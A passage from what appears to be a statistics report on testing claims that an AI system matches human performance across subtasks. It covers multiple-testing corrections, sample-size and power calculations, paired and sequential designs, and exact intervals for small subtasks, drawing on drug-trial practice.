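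How much power a different test can add depends on the study. Brown, Hwang and Munk (1997), in *An Unbiased Test for the Bioequivalence Problem*, constructed a test that can declare two drugs equivalent at any observed difference if the data are noisy enough. When the standard error was 55% of the margin, two identical drugs were nearly twice as likely to pass this test as the ordinary one. The gain was negligible when the standard error was below 40% of the margin or the ordinary test already had more than 80% power. They note that well-designed studies often fall in this range.

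Berger's 1988 paper also cites a result that, under various conditions, the ordinary rule is the most powerful rule in which better results never turn a pass into a fail. This seems decisive for capability claims, because a developer who wants a more powerful test would have to accept that its AI could sometimes fail for scoring too well. Collecting more answers is a better way to gain power.

### At least one subtask

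Testing many subtasks does call for a correction if the analyst claims only that the AI matches humans on at least one of them, because each test is another chance to succeed by luck. FDA calculates that with a 2.5% error rate per test, the chance of at least one false success is about 5% for two independent endpoints, 7% for three and 22% for ten. With the running example's 5% rate and ten subtasks, it is 40%, as calculated earlier. Positive correlation between the tests usually reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

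One of the FDA's examples is a treatment for burns that might either speed up healing or reduce scarring. Either benefit would be enough for approval, so the company has two routes and needs a correction. With the Bonferroni correction, ten tests might each have a 0.5% error rate, which keeps the chance of at least one false positive to at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The company can also divide the error rate unequally, giving more of it to the most important outcomes, as long as it fixes the shares in advance.

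### Naming the subtasks that pass

Evaluators often want to publish a list of the subtasks on which an AI matches humans. Such a list is wrong if even one entry is wrong, and a longer list has more chances to be wrong. The Bonferroni correction handles this, but Holm's method, published in 1979, is at least as powerful and just as safe. For K subtasks, the analyst does the following:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
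2. Compare the smallest with 5%/K, the next with 5%/(K − 1), and so on, ending with the largest, which needs only to be below 5%.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. The list contains only the subtasks before that point.

Suppose the AI truly fails three of ten subtasks. Until one of the three is wrongly added to the list, at least three subtasks remain off it, so the threshold is at most 5%/3. The chance that any of the three has a p-value that low is at most 3 × 5%/3, or 5%. The same argument works for any number of failed subtasks and doesn't assume that the tests are independent.

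In the next table, the humans score 80% on every subtask, and each score comes from 200 answers. The last column applies to the claim about r subtasks, which is discussed below.

| Rank r | AI score | p-value | Holm's threshold | (11 − r) × p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | under 0.0001 | 0.0050 | under 0.0001 |
| 2 | 86% | under 0.0001 | 0.0056 | under 0.0001 |
| 3 | 84% | 0.0001 | 0.0063 | 0.001 |
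| 4 | 82% | 0.0011 | 0.0071 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 81% | 0.0027 | 0.0083 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 80% | 0.0062 | 0.0100 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 79% | 0.0129 | 0.0125 | 0.052 |
| 8 | 78% | 0.0247 | 0.0167 | 0.074 |
| 9 | 77% | 0.0441 | 0.0250 | 0.088 |
| 10 | 74% | 0.1703 | 0.0500 | 0.170 |

Nine of the ten subtasks pass at 5% without a correction. Holm's method passes six, because the seventh-smallest p-value is just above its threshold. The Bonferroni correction, which uses a threshold of 0.005 for every subtask, would pass only five. The claim about every subtask fails because the tenth subtask does not pass even without a correction.

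Researchers who compare language-processing programs have often skipped this step. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) reanalysed a comparison of two programs that judge whether product reviews are positive. The programs learned from reviews of one product type and classified reviews of another, in 12 combinations. The difference was significant at the 5% level in ten combinations, but remained significant in only six after Holm's correction.

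The p-values here should be one-sided. In another of their examples, Dror and colleagues compare two programs that label parts of speech in 23 languages, and Holm's method selects six languages. In three of these (Tamil, Basque and Indonesian), the supposedly better program had the lower accuracy. The p-values apparently came from tests for a difference in either direction.

Holm's method can also fail to list any subtask when the claim about every subtask passes easily. If the AI and the humans both get 160 of 200 items right on each of ten subtasks, every p-value is 0.0062, which is above Holm's first threshold of 0.005. The analyst can still list all ten subtasks, since the claim about every subtask covers them.

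An evaluator might plan to claim that the AI is no worse on every subtask if possible, and otherwise list the subtasks that pass. *Hochberg's procedure* allows this. It uses Holm's thresholds but starts from the largest p-value. If that is below 5%, all the subtasks pass. If not, the evaluator compares the second-largest with 2.5%, and so on, until a p-value falls below its threshold. That subtask then passes, along with all those with smaller p-values. The procedure would list all ten subtasks in the 160-of-200 example and six in the table. The FDA cautions that the procedure controls the error rate for independent tests but not for every kind of dependence. If the evaluator is unsure whether it does so for their tests, splitting the error rate is a safe alternative, for example 4% for the claim about every subtask and 1% for Holm's method.

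An AI that has passed on every subtask may be better than humans on some of them. To identify those, the evaluator can add a second stage that tests each subtask for superiority, using Holm's method at 5%. The overall risk of making any false claim still doesn't exceed 5%. If the AI truly fails a subtask, the evaluator reaches the second stage at most 5% of the time. If it fails none, only the second stage can produce a false claim, and Holm's method limits that risk to 5%. The evaluator has to fix the order of the two stages in advance.

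### At least r of ten subtasks

Between "at least one" and "every" lie claims such as "at least eight of the ten". Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller developed tests for these in 2008, under the name *partial conjunction*. If p₍ᵣ₎ is the r-th smallest of K p-values, the simplest p-value for the claim that the AI matches humans on at least r subtasks is

(K − r + 1) × p₍ᵣ₎.

The hardest case is when the AI matches humans on r − 1 subtasks and fails the other K − r + 1. In that case, r p-values can be small only if at least one failed subtask produces a small one by chance. Multiplying by K − r + 1 is a Bonferroni correction for the number of failed subtasks.

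With r = 1, the formula is the ordinary Bonferroni correction. *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (2021) points out that with r = K, the multiplier is 1 and the analyst needs only the largest p-value to be below 5%, which is the intersection-union test again. The correction shrinks as the claim grows stronger because a stronger claim is false even if the AI fails only a few subtasks, which leaves fewer chances of a lucky pass.

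An evaluator who fixed r = 8 in advance would look only at the eighth row of the table, where the p-value is 3 × 0.0247 = 0.074 and the claim fails. An evaluator with no particular r in mind can test r = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stop at the first failure. According to *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2012), this procedure gives a lower confidence bound on the number of true successes. In the table, the bound is six subtasks, the same number that Holm's method lists.

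If the tests are independent, a method based on the work of R. A. Fisher can support a larger number. Its p-value for "at least r" is the probability that a chi-squared variable with 2(K − r + 1) degrees of freedom exceeds

−2 × (ln p₍ᵣ₎ + … + ln p₍K₎).

For r = 9, the last two p-values in the table give −2 × (ln 0.0441 + ln 0.1703) = 9.78. With four degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.044, so the data support a match on at least nine subtasks. The evaluator can't say which nine, because Fisher's method gains its power by pooling moderate evidence from several subtasks. Dror and colleagues found a more extreme case when they compared two programs that analyse sentence structure in seven kinds of text. Only two differences were significant individually, but Fisher's method supported at least five.

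Fisher's method is unreliable when the tests depend on one another. Dror and colleagues simulated 100 comparisons with no true differences, two thirds of them in two groups of correlated results. Fisher's method produced at least one false positive 23% of the time, while the Bonferroni version did so less than 5% of the time. AI tests often use the same people for every subtask, so an unusually weak group would make the AI look good on all of them. The Bonferroni version is safer for such tests.

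### When a correction makes the claim easier

A correction always makes it harder to reject the null hypothesis. In a non-inferiority test, rejection supports a match, so a correction makes a match harder to establish. Under the faulty rule of declaring a match when no subtask shows a significant shortfall, a correction makes a false claim of a match more likely, even if the analyst meant it as a precaution.

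The next table adds a Bonferroni correction to the earlier pass rates for an AI that is 10 points worse than humans on all ten subtasks. The correction raises the cut-off for a significant shortfall from 1.96 standard errors to 2.81.

| Items per subtask | No correction | Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31% | 82% |
| 50 | 9% | 60% |
| 200 | under 0.01% | 2% |

The correction is meant for a critic who claims that the AI is worse than humans on some named subtask, since each of the ten tests could give a false alarm. A developer can't use it to support a claim that the AI is no worse than humans on every subtask.

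Companies that test changes to websites and apps face the same choice with *guardrail metrics*, such as loading time or crash rate, which a change must not noticeably worsen. If a company launches a change only after showing that every guardrail is no worse by more than a set margin, it can test each one at the full error rate. If it instead launches unless there is statistically significant harm to at least one guardrail, correcting for the number of guardrails lets more harmful changes through.

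### Choosing among model versions

The intersection-union result protects against false claims when one AI system is tested on many subtasks, but not when many systems are tested. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model. Each is exactly at the margin on one subtask and far above it on the other nine, so none matches humans on every subtask. Each version passes all ten tests about 5% of the time. If the results are independent, the probability that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the developer can announce that version without reporting the others.

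With five independent versions, the chance that at least one wrongly passes is 23%, and with 50 it is 92%. Real versions usually share test items and human answers, so their results are similar and the risk is smaller, but it can still be far above 5%. Trying different prompts or settings and keeping the best has the same effect. Drug trials that test several doses have a similar problem, and the FDA expects companies to list all planned doses and analyses beforehand and correct for them.

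The best solution is to choose a version using one set of items and then test only that version on new items. This keeps the false claim rate at or below 5%, however many versions the developer tried. If no new items are available, the developer can apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of versions. With 20 versions, each subtask is tested at the 0.25% level (5%/20). The ten subtasks need no further correction, so dividing by 200 would be needlessly strict. Even with the correction for versions alone, an AI that scores the same 80% as humans would need 253 answers per side to pass a subtask, compared with 87 new answers per side for a version chosen beforehand.

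Developers don't need to correct for each other's models. Niehaus and colleagues observe that the FDA is almost certain to approve some ineffective drug eventually, and if it tried to hold the risk of even one such approval across all its decisions to 5%, it would hardly ever approve anything. Each company's claim about its own model is likewise a separate decision. But if one developer tests 20 versions and will announce only the best, its single claim has 20 chances to succeed.

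## How many items does each subtask need?

The tests described so far limit false claims to about 5% regardless of the number of items. The number of items instead affects their power, which an evaluator can calculate before collecting any answers.

### One subtask

Let a be the AI's true accuracy, h the humans', M the margin and n the number of answers from each side. The calculation takes four steps:

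1. The AI passes if the observed difference is more than 1.645 standard errors above −M.
2. Over many repetitions, the observed difference follows a bell curve centred on the true difference, a − h, with standard deviation SE = √(V/n), where V = a(1 − a) + h(1 − h).
3. The power is therefore Φ((M + a − h)/SE − 1.645), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.
4. To get a chosen power, the number in the outer brackets must equal z, the point on the bell curve with that share below it. Solving for n gives

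n = (1.645 + z)² × V / (M + a − h)².

For 80% power, z is 0.842. If the AI and the humans both have a true accuracy of 80%, V is 0.32, and the formula gives 6.18 × 0.32/0.01, or 198 items. *Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* gives the same formula but uses the cut-off for a 2.5% error rate.

The formula gives a slightly low number because it uses a normal approximation. For accuracies of 90%, a margin of 5 points and 80% power, it gives 446 answers per side, while the trial-planning program *artbin*, which uses a more accurate test, gives 457. Adding a few per cent covers the difference in tests of this size.

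### All ten subtasks

In this report, *joint power* means the chance of passing every subtask. If the results on different subtasks are independent, it is the product of the chances of passing each one. Hunter, Miratrix and Porter (2023), in *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)*, call it *complete power*, to distinguish it from the power of each test and from the chance of passing at least one subtask.

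The table shows both kinds of power for an AI exactly as good as humans on all ten subtasks. The last column gives the margin needed for such an AI to have an 80% chance of passing all ten.

| Items per subtask | Passes one subtask | Passes all ten | Margin for 80% joint power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 0.0025% | 29 points |
| 100 | 55% | 0.25% | 21 points |
| 200 | 80% | 11% | 15 points |
| 400 | 97% | 74% | 10.3 points |
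| 800 | 99.96% | 99.6% | 7.3 points |

With 200 items per subtask, each subtask's test has respectable power, but an AI that is no worse than humans on every subtask would still fail the overall test about nine times in ten. With 50 items per subtask, the overall test is pointless, because such an AI would pass only once in 40,000 attempts.

Joint power also explains why an evaluator can't simply split an existing test into parts. This AI has a 97% chance of showing that it matches humans overall on a 400-item test. If the same test is divided into ten subtasks of 40 items each, the AI's chance of passing all ten is about 1 in 170,000.

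To get joint power P on K independent subtasks, the evaluator plans each subtask with power P^(1/K). For 80% joint power on ten subtasks, the planned power is 97.8% per subtask, which raises z, the normal quantile for power, from 0.842 to 2.013.

| Subtasks | Power needed on each | Items each, 80% joint power | Total items | Items each, 90% joint power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 198 | 198 | 275 |
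| 2 | 89.4% | 269 | 538 | 344 |
| 5 | 95.6% | 361 | 1,805 | 434 |
| 10 | 97.8% | 429 | 4,290 | 501 |
| 20 | 98.9% | 495 | 9,900 | 566 |
| 57 | 99.6% | 594 | 33,858 | 662 |

The last row corresponds to MMLU, which has 57 subjects. Going from ten subtasks to 57 increases the items needed in each by only 38%, because the tails of a bell curve thin out quickly. The total still rises almost eightfold because there are 5.7 times as many subtasks.

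Drug developers face a smaller version of this problem. The FDA notes that a trial with 80% power on each of two independent endpoints has only a 64% chance of succeeding on both, and suggests planning for about 90% power on each. It advises developers to think carefully before requiring success on more than two. In an example from *Which endpoints should be applied in interventional trials*, a trial needs 64 participants per group with one endpoint and 83 with two. The increase is larger in an example from Smart Data Analysis and Statistics' *sampleSize parallel*, where a bioequivalence trial that must succeed on five independent measures needs 68 people per group, compared with about 37 for one measure using the formula above.

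### When results on different subtasks are related

Assuming that the ten results are independent is reasonable if each subtask has its own items and its own human participants. If the same people take every subtask, an unusually strong or weak group shifts all ten results in the same direction. The AI's passes then tend to occur together, which raises its chance of passing all ten.

Phillips (2009), in *Power for Testing Multiple Instances of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure*, derives the exact joint power for several bioequivalence measures. It depends on the correlations but remains below the power of any single test. In the running example, the effect of correlation is as follows:

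| Items per subtask | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11% | 39% | 80% |
| 400 | 74% | 84% | 97% |

The relevant correlation is between the errors in the estimated differences, not between the abilities. If different people take the arithmetic and reading subtasks, the sampling errors are unrelated, even if people who are good at arithmetic also tend to be good at reading. A forum thread on bioequivalence, *Power of two combined TOST*, quotes a software manual that makes the same distinction for two measures of a drug in the blood.

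An evaluator who doesn't know the correlation can plan for the worst case by using 438 items per subtask instead of 429. However the tests are related, the chance of failing at least one can't exceed the sum of the ten separate chances of failing. If each subtask has 98% power, that sum is at most 20%, so the joint power is at least 80%. Planning for fewer than 429 items based on a guessed correlation would be risky. Asking the same few people to take every subtask is also a poor way to save items, because it makes each human score noisier.

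### What moves the numbers

The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from ten independent subtasks and 80% joint power.

| Change | Items per subtask |
|---|---|
| None | 429 |
| Margin of 15 points | 191 |
| Margin of 5 points | 1,713 |
| AI truly 5 points better on every subtask | 171 |
| AI truly 3 points worse on every subtask | 921 |
| AI truly 5 points worse on every subtask | 1,860 |
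| AI and humans both at 50% | 669 |
| AI and humans both at 95% | 128 |
| Error rate of 2.5% per test | 506 |

Of the values the evaluator chooses, the margin has the largest effect on the number of items needed, because it is squared in the formula. Lowering the error rate from 5% to 2.5% adds only 18% to that number.

The AI's true accuracy matters just as much, because the test has to distinguish it from an accuracy 10 points below the humans'. An AI that is 5 points better than the humans is 15 points above that limit, so it needs fewer items than one that is 5 points worse, which is only 5 points above it. Schumi and Wittes show the same pattern in a drug trial with a 50% success rate and a 5-point margin. The trial needs about 2,100 patients per group if the drugs are equally good, 1,000 if the new drug is 2.5 points better, and 550 if it is 5 points better.

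A developer who expects the AI to be a few points behind people on one subtask should therefore choose that subtask's sample size based on the expected shortfall, because assuming equal accuracy gives too few items. The figure of 128 items for accuracies of 95% is also misleadingly low, because a 10-point margin lets the AI make three times as many errors as people. If it may make at most 1.5 times as many, the margin is 2.5 points and the subtask needs about 2,000 items.

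The two sides can give different numbers of answers, and AI answers usually cost much less, so the evaluator can collect more of them. With four AI answers for every human one, each of the ten subtasks needs 268 human answers. Even with unlimited AI answers, each subtask needs about 215 human answers, because the noise in the human score remains.

Related items provide less information than the same number of independent items. If groups of g items share a passage or a template, and differences within a group have correlation r, the required number of items grows by a factor of 1 + (g − 1) × r. With ten questions per passage and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so a requirement of 429 items rises to about 815.

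The number of items needed can grow by a much larger factor. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) calculates how many items it takes to tell apart neighbouring models in a ranking on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 14 subjects. For one pair, the number rose from 432 to 13,621 once the calculation allowed for the gap between the models varying by subject. Making a separate claim about each subject avoids this increase, but shared passages and templates within a subject can still raise the number of items needed.

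### Giving the AI and people the same items

So far, the AI and the humans have answered different items. In a *paired* design, they answer the same ones, so an unusually hard selection lowers both scores and some of the noise cancels out in the difference between them.

Score each item +1 if only the AI gets it right, −1 if only the human does, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of these scores is the difference in accuracy. Its standard error depends on the *discordance rate* D, the share of items that exactly one of them gets right:

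SE = √((D − d²)/n), where d is the difference in accuracy.

When d is zero, D replaces V in the sample-size formula. If the AI and the humans each score 80% and their mistakes are unrelated, D is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, and pairing doesn't reduce the number of items needed. If they tend to miss the same items, D is lower and fewer items are needed.

| Discordance rate | Items for one subtask | Items for each of ten |
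|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62 | 134 |
| 20% | 124 | 268 |
| 32% | 198 | 429 |
| 40% | 248 | 536 |

Suppose the AI and the humans answer the same 60 items. Both are right on 42, only the AI on six, only the humans on six, and neither on six. Each side scores 80% and the discordance rate is 20%. The standard error is 5.8 points and the lower bound is −9.5, so the AI passes. Ignoring the pairing would raise the standard error to 7.3 points and move the lower bound to −12.0, so the AI would fail.

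Ignoring the pairing usually just wastes data, but it can also lead to false claims. The bottom row of the table shows the extreme case, where the AI and the humans never miss the same item. The unpaired formula then understates the noise, and an AI at the margin could pass nearly 8% of the time.

In 40 comparisons between language models on four benchmarks, Kotawala found that the paired calculation always gave a smaller required number of items than the unpaired one, by a median factor of 2.15. To check the formula on real data, Kotawala repeatedly drew samples of the size it gave for 80% power in three of the comparisons. The tests detected the difference 80% to 83% of the time.

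The savings are larger still for models that are nearly copies of each other. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, studied models that developers had compressed, usually by storing their numbers less precisely so that they run more cheaply. For 80% power, a 5% error rate and a margin m, Singh's formula is

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √D / m)².

Singh took the discordance rates from 1,707 published comparisons of a compressed model with its original. The table gives the results for a margin of 2 points.

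| Benchmark | Median discordance rate | Items, paired | Items, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 3.4% | 519 | 7,617 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | 7,233 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 2,671 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 14.0% | 2,164 | 7,727 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | 7,722 |

GPQA was the hardest benchmark, with the original models typically scoring 37% compared with 49% on MMLU, but it needs only about a third as many items as MMLU because compression changed fewer of the answers. Two models can also have similar scores and a high discordance rate. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 GSM8K problems. They scored within 0.6 points of each other but disagreed on 17.7% of the problems, and at that rate a test with a 2-point margin needs 2,730 items.

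Singh presents these numbers as requirements for an equivalence test, but they are too low for that. The formula gives each of the two one-sided tests 80% power, and both must pass. Two identical models would pass both only 60% of the time, and raising this to 80% takes about 39% more items, or roughly 3,000 for MMLU. The numbers in the table are correct for a non-inferiority test, which has only the lower limit.

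They are still a poor guide to comparisons with people. A compressed model makes most of the same mistakes as its original, whereas an AI and a person may fail for different reasons. If their mistakes are unrelated and both score 80%, the discordance rate is 32%, and one subtask with a 2-point margin takes about 4,950 items. Evaluators should measure the rate in a pilot study with real participants, or assume the mistakes are unrelated if they can't.

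Averaging several answers to each item reduces a different source of noise, the randomness in the AI's answers. An AI that answers an item correctly 70% of the time may fail on any one attempt, so several attempts give a better estimate of that 70%. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), combining pairing with averaging lets evaluators comparing two models detect a difference several times smaller than they otherwise could.

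The gain is smaller when only the AI can repeat its answers. Suppose item easiness has a standard deviation of 20 points for both the AI and people, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two. With one answer from each side, the discordance rate is 28%, and each of ten subtasks needs 375 items. Having the AI answer each item ten times reduces this to 231, but repetition doesn't help if the AI gives the same answer every time. Having ten different people answer each item as well reduces it to 86, but raises the number of human answers per subtask from 231 to 860. Repeating human answers therefore makes sense only when good items are harder to find than people.

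### Dividing a fixed budget

An evaluator with a fixed number of items first has to decide how many subtasks to divide them into. With 2,000 items, an AI as good as humans has an 86% chance of passing all five subtasks of 400 items, an 11% chance of passing all ten of 200, and almost no chance of passing all twenty of 100. A shorter list is easier to pass partly because its broader subtasks can hide a weakness.

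Splitting the items equally among the subtasks gives the highest joint power if the subtasks are alike, but works badly if one is much harder to pass. For example, an evaluator might have at most 4,290 items for ten subtasks, where the AI is as good as humans on nine and truly 5 points worse on the tenth, which still counts as a match.

| Split | Items on each of the nine | Items on the tenth | Joint power |
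|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 429 | 429 | 45% |
| Equal power | 321 | 1,401 | 52% |
| Best split | 371 | 951 | 58% |

Moving items to the weak subtask helps until the loss of power on the other nine outweighs the gain on the tenth. The evaluator can find the best split by assigning items in small batches, giving each batch to the subtask where it most increases the logarithm of the power. Each extra batch on a subtask helps less than the one before, so this method doesn't get stuck on a poor split.

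With a larger budget, giving every subtask equal power is simpler than finding the best split and nearly as good. Reaching 80% joint power takes about 5,720 items with equal power and about 5,460 with the best split. For equal power, the evaluator makes each subtask's number of items proportional to V/(M + a − h)². In a paired design where the AI and the humans are equally accurate, this becomes D/M², so a subtask with half the usual margin gets four times as many items.

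Both rules depend on true accuracies, which nobody knows in advance. A pilot study or an earlier model can give rough estimates, but the evaluator shouldn't count the pilot's items in the final test if their scores were used to decide how many more to collect.

Testing the subtasks in a well-chosen order can also reduce the number of items needed. Because the AI must pass every subtask, the evaluator can start with the one where it seems weakest and stop if it fails. Stopping early can't increase the risk of a false claim, since it gives the AI no extra chance to pass. If the AI fails the first subtask, the evaluator has used 429 items instead of 4,290.

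### Adding items until the claim passes

If an evaluator collects more items and retests whenever a subtask fails narrowly, each new test gives a bad AI another chance to pass by luck. Suppose the AI is exactly at the margin on one subtask and far above it on the others. If the evaluator tests that subtask after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 items and stops at the first pass, the false claim rate is about 13% instead of the 5% for a single test. With ten equally spaced tests it is about 17%, and an evaluator who kept testing indefinitely would eventually pass the AI.

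A *sequential design* lets the evaluator run several tests by making each one stricter. The evaluator fixes the number of tests and their cut-offs before collecting data. *Samples in randomized clinical trials with interim analysis* (Saaibi Meléndez, Botero-Rodríguez and Rincón Rodríguez, 2023) explains the two best-known versions. Pocock's version uses the same cut-off every time, while O'Brien and Fleming's starts with a very high cut-off and ends close to the one used for a single test. The table shows the cut-offs for five equally spaced tests.

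| Share of items collected | Ordinary test, repeated | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.645 | 2.122 | 3.915 |
| 40% | 1.645 | 2.122 | 2.769 |
| 60% | 1.645 | 2.122 | 2.261 |
| 80% | 1.645 | 2.122 | 1.958 |
| 100% | 1.645 | 2.122 | 1.751 |
| **False claim rate** | **about 13%** | **5%** | **5%** |

The stricter cut-offs raise the maximum number of items. With ten subtasks and 80% joint power, O'Brien and Fleming's design needs at most 454 items per subtask, compared with 429 when each subtask is tested only once. Pocock's design may need up to 548.

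An AI that is truly 5 points better than humans on a subtask has about an 84% chance of passing O'Brien and Fleming's design early, by the second test, after 182 items. This design seems the better choice for most evaluators because it adds little to the maximum number of items.

Each subtask can follow its own sequential plan at the full 5%, because the intersection-union argument still applies.

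Some evaluators, such as public leaderboards that keep adding models and results, can't fix the number of tests in advance. They can use *anytime-valid* tests, whose cut-offs are strict enough to keep the false claim rate at 5% even if the analyst checks after every item and stops at any point. These tests need more items. On MMLU-Pro's 12,032 items, Kotawala found that such a test took about 2.15 times as many items as a single test. At that ratio, the 429 items per subtask would rise to about 920.

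## How should a subtask with only a few items be tested?

Showing that an AI matches humans on each of ten subtasks can take over 400 items per subtask, and many tests have far fewer. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, which has around 300 mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the bell-curve approximation used so far, but that approximation can fail badly with so few items.

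### Why the usual interval fails

If an AI gets ten out of ten items right, the estimated standard error is √(1 × 0/10) = 0, so the lower bound on its accuracy is 100%, even though an AI with a true accuracy of 80% would get all ten right about 11% of the time. The estimated variance is also zero for an agent that succeeds in all five of its runs.

The formula estimates the noise from the score itself, so when luck pushes an AI's score too high and close to 100%, the standard error is also too small. Suppose human accuracy is known to be 80%, so the AI's true accuracy must be above 70% to count as no worse. If its true accuracy is exactly 70%, it should pass only 5% of the time. On a subtask of ten items, it passes the usual test by getting nine or ten right, which happens 15% of the time.

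Bowyer and colleagues measured the problem by simulating results for 100 true accuracies drawn at random between 0 and 100%. For each accuracy, they generated 200 sets of results at each size of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. They then measured the interval's *coverage*, which is how often it contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 items, the usual 95% interval had a coverage of only 92.5%. On real results from a 15-question mathematics competition and a 20-question test of tool use, some intervals had no width at all and others extended beyond 100%.

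Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a similar study for the evalstats software package. Arawjo ran 2,000 simulations per setting, using twelve true accuracies from 2% to 98%, and then drew small samples from the results of large benchmarks. All the intervals in the table should have 95% coverage.

| Method | 15 items | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
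| Usual interval, simulated results | 69% | 80% | 88% | 90% | 91% |
| Usual interval, real results | 85% | 91% | 93% | 94% | 95% |
| Bootstrap, simulated results | 69% | 80% | 88% | 90% | 91% |
| Wilson interval, simulated results | 96% | 96% | 95% | 96% | 95% |

The simulated figures look worse than the real ones, probably because seven of the twelve accuracies were within 10 points of 0 or 100%, where the usual interval is least reliable. With a true accuracy of 98% and 15 items, the AI gets every item right 74% of the time, and the interval then excludes the true accuracy. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed answers many times, is no better, because resampling ten correct answers always gives ten correct answers.

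### When the standard is a fixed number

If the AI has to beat a fixed bar, the safest method is the *Clopper-Pearson* bound. It is the accuracy at which the AI would do at least as well as it did exactly 5% of the time. If the AI gets all n items right, the bound L satisfies Lⁿ = 0.05, so

L = 0.05^(1/n).

If the AI gets all five items right, the exact lower bound L on its accuracy is 54.9%. An AI that is wrong on nearly half of such items would still have a 5% chance of getting all five right. Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 items. An exact bound doesn't need this cut-off because it is valid even with five items, but with so few it is usually too low to support a claim.

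Evaluators sometimes choose tasks that any competent person can do. If they assume that people solve every item and set a margin of 10 points, the bar for the AI system is 90%. This is the strictest possible assumption about people, so if people actually score lower, it can't cause a false claim that the system is no worse.

The *Wilson interval* is a popular alternative. For each candidate accuracy, it uses the noise that an AI with that accuracy would have, so it doesn't collapse when every answer is right. With an observed score p and z = 1.645, its lower bound is

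(p + z²/2n − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. They consider the Clopper-Pearson interval too wide. Arawjo also chooses Wilson. The next table compares the methods for an AI that makes no errors. The last column shows how often an AI with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would pass, given the number of items in the column before it.

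| Method | Lower bound for 5 out of 5 | Items needed to pass a 90% bar | False claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual interval | 100% | 1 | 90% |
| Wilson | 64.9% | 25 | 7.2% |
| Bayesian | 60.7% | 28 | 5.2% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 54.9% | 29 | 4.7% |

Wilson does well in both studies because they measure two-sided coverage averaged over many accuracies. A claim that an AI matches humans depends only on the lower end of the interval, often at high accuracies, where the Wilson bound can be too high. Clopper-Pearson seems the better choice for a fixed bar, since its false-positive rate never exceeds the 5% limit and it needs only four more items here.

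The AI can make some errors and still pass if the subtask has more items. For a 90% bar, the table shows how many items are needed to allow each number of errors, and the chance that an AI with a true accuracy of 98% passes.

| Errors allowed | Items per subtask | Items for ten subtasks | Passes one subtask | Passes all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 290 | 56% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 46 | 460 | 77% | 7% |
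| 2 | 61 | 610 | 88% | 27% |
| 3 | 76 | 760 | 93% | 50% |
| 4 | 89 | 890 | 97% | 71% |
| 5 | 103 | 1,030 | 98% | 84% |

With 29 items in each of the ten subtasks, the AI must answer all 290 correctly. Even at 98% accuracy, it will do so only about once in 350 attempts. Allowing up to five errors per subtask requires 103 items in each, about three and a half times as many, but gives the AI a good chance of passing.

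The exact number of items matters too. With 45 items, the AI still can't make any errors, so its chance of passing one subtask is only 40%, lower than with 29 items. With 46 items, it can make one error, and the chance rises to 77%. Evaluators should therefore choose one of the sizes in the table and fix it in advance. Starting with 29 items and extending the test to 46 whenever the AI makes exactly one error raises the false claim rate to about 7%.

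A lower accuracy threshold can be tested with fewer items. In the running example, with human accuracy treated as exactly 80%, the AI must beat 70%. Showing that it does takes nine items if the AI makes no errors, or 14 if it makes one. But an AI exactly as accurate as the humans would get all nine right only 13% of the time.

These calculations assume that the items are independent. Bowyer and colleagues found that on small tests with grouped questions, such as several about one passage, normal-theory intervals had poor coverage even when corrected for the grouping. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups came close to the intended coverage.

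### When people's answers are noisy too

If the human score comes from a sample of answers, and the AI answered different items, the analyst must compare two noisy proportions. Suppose the AI gets 19 of 20 right and the humans get 18 of 20. The usual lower bound on the difference is −8.6 points, so the AI passes if the allowed margin is 10 points.

*Newcombe's method* builds the bound from two Wilson intervals. If l is the lower Wilson bound for the AI and u is the upper one for the humans, the lower bound on the difference is

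(â − ĥ) − √((â − l)² + (u − ĥ)²).

Here l is 80.4% and u is 96.6%, which gives a bound of −11.0 points, and the AI fails.

The *Farrington-Manning test* reaches the same verdict by a different method. The analyst finds the pair of accuracies that best fits the results while being exactly 10 points apart, here 84.3% for the AI and 94.3% for the humans. This pair gives a standard error of 9.6 points, compared with 8.3 from the observed scores. The observed difference of +5 points is 15 points above the margin of −10, or 1.56 standard errors, which is below the cut-off of 1.645.

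The AI still passes under both methods in the earlier example, where it got 18 of 20 right and the humans got 16. The choice of method matters most when accuracies are high. The table shows the false claim rates when each side gives 20 answers and the AI is exactly 10 points worse than the humans.

| True human accuracy | Usual test | Newcombe | Farrington-Manning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.7% | 5.6% | 5.4% |
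| 95% | 7.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 100% | 12.2% | 0% | 0% |

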